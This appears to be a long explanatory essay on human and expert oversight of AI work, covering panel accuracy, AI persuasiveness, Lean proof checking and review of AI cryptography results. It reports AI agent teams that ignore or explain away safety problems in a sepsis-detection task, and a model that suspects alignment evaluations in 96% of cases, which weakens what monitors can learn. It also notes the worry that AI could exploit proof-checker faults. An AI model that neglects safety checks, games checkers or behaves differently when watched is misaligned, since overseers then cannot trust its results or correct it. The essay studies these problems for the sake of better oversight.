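|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, facts | 75% | 81% | 88% | 89% | – |
| *Across Diverse Tasks* | 44% | 50% | 69% | 69% | 78% |
| *For AI Safety* | – | 63% | 65% | no average gain | 78% |

The last column assumes that someone always picks the right answer if either the committee or the AI has it. On the safety tasks, the committee was right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so there were many AI errors that people could correct. But the committee was also wrong on 15.5% of items where the AI was right, and none of the routing methods reliably distinguished these cases. The researchers picked tasks on which models scored below 70% in screening, so AI systems would do better on many other tasks.

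The committees were less useful for oversight when they had AI assistance. In one version, people saw three possible answers from the AI, in random order, with a short reason for each. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on questions where Sonnet was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The number of AI errors that a committee could correct dropped from 127 to about 71 per 1,000 items. Accuracy at recognizing detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. These comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop.

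Offering people alternative answers did not help much because they seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about whether a model was lying, people who chose from a list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when the AI's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right.

Other recent experiments also found that people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. More detailed explanations made them more likely to follow the AI but no better at noticing its errors. Experience in the subject may help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for laypeople.

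AI advice can also make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) simulated committees from individual cancer diagnoses. Without AI, individuals were right 68% of the time and committees 71%, but committees would have reached 76% if their members' mistakes had been independent. When people had AI help during the task, they were more accurate, their remaining errors were more varied, and voting improved accuracy more. Advice can remove a mistake that most people share if the AI gets that case right, but it can give everyone the same new mistake if the AI is wrong.

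A panel can avoid the second problem by collecting its members' judgments before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgments gives better results than showing people the AI's advice. In one experiment it reanalyzes, 21 doctors diagnosed 504 lesions from colonoscopy videos, first without AI diagnoses and then, at least two weeks later, with them.

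Nikolas Zöller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). They pooled physicians' and language models' diagnoses of written medical cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different errors. Physicians have years of training, unlike the volunteers in most of the experiments above, so their diagnoses can improve a group's accuracy even when the models are strong.

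### When a group discusses the advice

Experiments in which people discuss an AI's advice are rarer than those that pool votes or diagnoses from nominal groups, whose members don't confer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues asked individuals and groups to judge how likely defendants were to reoffend, with advice from an AI model. The groups relied on the advice more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but were more confident than individuals when they overturned wrong advice.

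Nobody can prove in advance that a particular person will reoffend, so group members couldn't show each other which answer was right and probably went with the majority. An AI's recommendation may then work like an extra vote for one side. The result might be different if the groups were judging a proof or a program.

Older group research offers little guidance on groups where one member is clearly more capable than the rest, because in most of the experiments the members were roughly equal or the best was only somewhat better than the others. Even when the crowd followed Irina Krush in its chess game against Kasparov, other strong players could dispute her analysis. When an AI system is clearly the best member, testing whether the group outperforms its best member also tests whether it does better than it would by simply accepting the AI's answers.

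Older groups also had no member who could out-argue all the others on almost any subject.

### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had good reasons to be persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their ratings moved after these discussions than after a chat about an unrelated topic.

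| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No one in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI.

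The AI also had an advantage in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

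Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). This is a serious problem for a reviewer, who may take a long explanation full of facts as a sign that someone has done the work properly.

The experiment differs from oversight in several ways. It used policy questions, most of which have no answer that someone can look up, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The listeners were paid volunteers who were not looking for errors. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders could no longer be detected. But even a temporary effect could lead a reviewer to approve a system by mistake.

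### Whether discussion spreads or checks the influence

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one-to-one conversations, so what a group would do with such arguments is an open question. The answer probably depends on how the group settles disagreements. Suppose an AI system gives a convincing but false argument to five reviewers, and each has an independent 60% chance of believing it. The social decision schemes from the research on demonstrability predict very different outcomes:

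| How the group decides | Chance that it accepts the false argument |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% |
| Majority rule | 68% |
| Truth supported wins (two doubters are enough) | 34% |
| Truth wins (one doubter is enough) | 8% |

Under majority rule, discussion makes things worse, because the members the AI has fooled outvote or win over the others. If a single doubter can show where the argument fails, discussion removes most of the danger. But the 8% figure is optimistic, because people who read the same argument are likely to share a blind spot. Those who are fooled will then repeat the AI's claims to one another as if each had confirmed them separately.

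The danger grows if the AI takes part in the discussion, because groups tend to follow whoever talks most, and an AI can answer every objection at length before anyone else finishes typing. A panel could limit it to short replies, and only in answer to questions. But short replies may leave out true information the panel needs, so the panel should still be able to request particular evidence.

It would also help if at least one reviewer examined the work before seeing the AI's argument. The two best scorers in Recchia and colleagues' study had never seen the AI's answer, though some of the worst scorers hadn't either. On a panel, this reviewer could raise objections for the others to check.

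### When AI agents leave the checking to others

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, some of which check the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as one agent working alone. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Each team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who wrote one part each.

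With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A single agent's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

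The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group feels less responsible for acting because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to four points among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

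This analysis relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it explained the gap on the news task much less well. A statistical adjustment of this kind also can't prove that the missing checks caused the harm. But the results of changing the team's organization point the same way:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers looked for safety problems |
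| Group chat | Helped in some cases |
| Every coder is told to take responsibility for safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| One coder becomes safety lead | Helped with most models on the sepsis task |
| Manager writes down the safety requirements | Helped a little, unevenly |
| Safety lead and written requirements together | Most reliable |

The safety lead was responsible for making sure the whole program met the safety goal, and could change anyone's files. The written requirements seem to have worked differently. They probably made each coder more cautious, but did not make agents test more. Teams that wrote consulting proposals also behaved more ethically when they had an independent ethics lead, and this effect was clearest with Claude Opus 4.1.

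Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on people. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others had also noticed it.

The causes are less similar. People may hold back because they are tired, afraid of embarrassment or unwilling to do more than their share. The agents more likely held back because their developers had trained them to follow instructions closely, and each coder's instructions covered only one part of the program. The AI teams are therefore most like a human panel that has divided up an argument, such as the four reviewers who each checked one step of the hospital's power plan.

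The experiment included no human groups, so it can't show that a safety lead would work as well for people. A human lead might lack the time to test everything or might not want to overrule a senior colleague. Trying the arrangement would still take little effort, but the lead would need the authority to stop a release. It would not help with flaws the lead can't recognize, and other reviewers may check less carefully once they know someone else is responsible for safety.

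## How expert communities checked AI results in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and cryptographers had to judge AI results that no person had found before, some on problems these experts had spent years trying to solve. Most volunteers in the experiments on AI oversight had only minutes to judge answers that somebody already knew.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. An advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended the release, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. The advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

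The manuscripts were in a public repository, so anyone could check them. OpenAI withdrew three within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one invalidated an argument and, as a result, a construction that the other two relied on.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, so at least 0.4% were wrong. The true share could be higher, because errors that come to light within a day are the easiest to find. On 7 October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had long worked toward proving one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. After a first evening with the AI's proof,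 she wrote that much of it was unclear or made no sense. She would have been an obvious choice for a review panel, yet she could not confirm the proof by reading it overnight. Aaronson was fairly confident in it anyway, because a computer program had checked it.

### What a proof checker settles

That program was *Lean*, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Someone writes the proof in Lean's language, in steps small enough for the program to test each one against the rules of logic. People checking a long proof make small mistakes that add up, but Lean applies the same rules to every step.

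De Moura (2026), who created Lean, points out in a talk that only a small part of it, the *kernel*, has to be free of faults for its proof checking to work, and that other programs can recheck the proofs the kernel accepts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, mentions a fault in Lean that could have let a false proof through, and raises the worry that AI systems might exploit such faults. Rechecking is worthwhile because a checker that other people wrote separately is less likely to have the same fault.

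Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for everyday use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had written in 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers this way.

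About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the papers that had it, because more than half of all the papers lacked Lean code and the same error led to all three withdrawals. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust it.

### What people still have to check

Lean can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what the paper claims. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

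This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. Slips that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone mistakenly defines "prime" so that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that every prime is even, because there are no primes to serve as counterexamples.

Checking a statement can take a long time if it depends on many definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. As of 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system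 had proved it. Most mistakes would have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but a mistake that made it easier to prove would have gone unnoticed.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Still, anyone who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been formally checked would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

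Reviewers also have to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code ran. The outside reviewer therefore depended on the company under review for a computer that could check its work.

A shared library reduces how much people have to read. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts check what goes into it. Once they check a definition, thousands of later proofs can use it. A wrong definition would spread just as widely, which is a reason to be careful with libraries that AI systems write in weeks. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly will probably cause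 lasting damage.

Lean cannot settle some disputes, because a formal proof can be valid even if the paper around it fails to credit earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers a dispute from August over whether OpenAI had followed academic norms in earlier results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards people expect of human mathematicians.

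### How experts came to understand one proof

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, obtained with an unreleased Claude model, of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d has variables that are all 0 or 1 and values between 0 and 1, and its value varies appreciably, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. The proof puts that influence at no less than about 1/d⁶. It follows that on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

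A startup told Aaronson about an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture several weeks before announcing it. By 8 November, a few days after the announcement, Lean had certified the proof and human experts had read and understood it. Guy Blanc of MIT and three colleagues at Stanford had written an exposition for other researchers. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) he cites the Lean certificate and the experts' reading as the two reasons for believing it. An earlier attempt by other people, which he had blogged about in 2019, had turned out to be wrong.

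Lean's certificate gave people who could not follow the proof a reason to accept it. The experts' exposition made the proof more demonstrable, since researchers who could never have found it can now follow why it works. Understanding a proof also helps people judge what the result implies, which Lean does not check. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told 137,000 followers on X that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only a kind of quantum advantage that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

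But this was only one result, and a famous one that whole research programs had tried to prove. Few of OpenAI's 372 problems will attract four people willing to write an exposition within weeks.

### A panel of cryptographers

Cryptographers organized themselves more formally. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent drafts of new results on *lattice cryptography* to independent cryptographers and the US government. Lattice cryptography protects data with math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are hard to solve. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that are meant to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM already protects connections in most web browsers and messages in Signal and iMessage.

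Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum attack on the kind of problem that both standards depend on. The two standards use *structured* lattices, whose regularities make the systems faster. The best practical attacks ignore this structure, on the assumption that structured lattices are as hard to break as any others, but the AI's attack exploits it. The field's many specialists had not found this weakness themselves, which raised the question of whether they could evaluate it once they saw it.

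Several people who received the drafts belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which has 21 named members from universities and companies, all serving in a personal capacity. The group went public on 29 November, amid rumors that AI had broken widely used encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). It published its assessment the next day, the same day Anthropic published the papers.

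CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far too slow to threaten the current standards. It even needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The new attack is faster only for extremely large problems. A simplified example with invented formulas shows how both can be true. Suppose that for a problem of size n, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n):

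| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2³³⁸⁰ steps |

The new attack performs better at the largest size, but neither attack is remotely possible at that size. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The standards also become stronger by adding components while keeping n at 256, so they do not increase n, which would help the attack most.

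CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would take. If these models tended to overlook the same things as the models that found the attack, the panel could have missed a faster version. An ordinary error in the estimate would matter less, because the conclusion would hold even if the attack took trillions of times less computation.

The panel was less sure about the future. It thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but left open whether they would make real systems easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining systems based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort each attempt had taken. Without such records, readers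 can't tell whether a system that no AI has broken is strong or has barely been tested.

A day later, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own analysis, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan also found no practical attack and told organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, but expected it to take weeks or months to work out the consequences for the standards. Ryan's agreement with CIRG is reassuring, but the two analyses were not fully independent, because Anthropic had already stated in its paper that the attack was impractical against the standards.

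### The panel compared with Delphi and structured meetings

CIRG took two weeks to go from the first drafts to a public statement, though only some members had the drafts from the start. A typical Delphi study takes months.

| | CIRG | Delphi | Computer-supported meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Public | Hidden from other panelists | Shown or hidden |
| First judgments | Procedure not published | Separate | Typed at the same time |
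| Result | One joint text | Median and spread | List, ranking or vote |
| Uncertainty | Described in words | Range of estimates | Spread of ratings |

A joint text was probably the right choice for the main conclusion. The attack's cost is calculated, so a member who finds a mistake can show the others where it is. A median of 21 guesses would have been worse than one calculation that several specialists had checked. Publishing the members' names also let outsiders judge their expertise and look up whether any of them had helped design the standards.

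Whether someone will improve the attack enough to matter is a forecast, and nobody can demonstrate the answer yet. On this question, readers learn less from the joint text than they would have from a Delphi panel. If each member had privately estimated the chance that someone breaks the smallest version of ML-KEM within ten years, the answers might all have been near 1%, or they might have ranged from 1% to 40%. The joint text would fit either case, but a bank planning its systems would want to know which it was. CIRG could have collected separate estimates in an afternoon and published the range with its statement.

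Outsiders cannot check every AI discovery in this way. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Secrecy makes sense here because publishing the details could help attackers before organizations switch to newer systems, but it also means the public has to rely on the companies and the government. The two companies' separate findings are some evidence that the weaknesses are real, but they cannot replace a panel that is free to publish its disagreement.

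### More results than reviewers

Both communities worked on results that people badly wanted to understand, whereas ordinary papers have to compete for attention. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that they still rose to 42,152 in October; because the cap applies to each person, the total can grow if more people submit.

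arXiv's moderators screen papers without checking whether they are correct. If two reviewers spent six hours each on every October submission, they would need about 506,000 hours. That is a month's work for some 3,400 people, and another batch would arrive the next month.

Difficult AI proofs take longer. The estimates below for OpenAI's release assume that a specialist needs 40 hours to check a paper and four hours to check a formal statement, that two people check each item, and that a working year has 1,600 hours:

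| What people check | Items | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper in full | 722 | 57,760 | 36 |
| Formal statements of theorems with Lean code | 290 | 2,320 | 1.5 |
| A random sample of papers in full | 60 | 4,800 | 3 |

If 1,000 mathematicians shared the full check equally, it would take each of them about 58 hours. That is possible, but mathematicians are not interchangeable. Perhaps a few dozen people could referee a proof in a narrow field, and they would also be needed for every other result in that field.

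Lean saves people much of the work of checking a proof. Anthropic models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code when Levent Alpöge used them to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Inspecting that much code would take about 240 person-years at the median rate of Lucent's software inspections, 22 person-hours per thousand lines. Lean checks the proof, so people can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. It doesn't help with work that has no formal statement, such as a recommendation on pensions.

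### What a sample misses

If nobody can check everything, an organizer can check a random sample. Suppose specialists read 60 of the 722 papers in full and find no errors. If 34 of the papers were wrong, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so the organizer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 34 are wrong. That holds only if the specialists notice every error in the papers they read. If they notice only half, nearly 70 papers could be wrong.

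Sampling works well for estimating how often errors occur but poorly for finding rare ones. A random sample of 60 would have had only about a 23% chance of including any of the three withdrawn papers.

It also treats papers as if they were independent. In OpenAI's release, an error in one paper invalidated two others, and an error in a result that 50 later papers use can do far more damage. Organizers should therefore check the most widely used results first and spend the remaining hours on a random sample of the rest, which can reveal kinds of error nobody expected.

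### Finished results and an agent's conduct

A proof does not change while people check it, so mathematicians can return to it next year with better tools. Its validity does not depend on what goal the AI system was pursuing when it wrote the proof. An accepted proof is no weaker if the system had detected that Lean would check it, as long as the statement is right and the checker has no exploitable fault.

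An agent's conduct is harder to check because the agent may behave differently when it thinks someone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

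Suppose an agent behaves well in all 100 test runs but suspects a test in 96 of them. Only the other four runs show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and an agent that misbehaved in half of such runs would still pass all four about 6% of the time. The 100 runs therefore cannot show whether the agent would behave as well in real use, and having more reviewers read the same runs would not help. The agent may behave just as well, either because suspecting a test does not change its behavior or because it also suspects tests in real use.

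Records of real use are better evidence if they are complete and the agent cannot edit them. There are far too many for people to read, and sampling works even less well for checking an agent's conduct than for checking papers. In the earlier example of five reviewers with one clue each, the agent's five odd events were alarming only in combination. If those events are scattered among 10,000 actions and reviewers read a random 1,000, they have less than a 1% chance of seeing at least three of the five.
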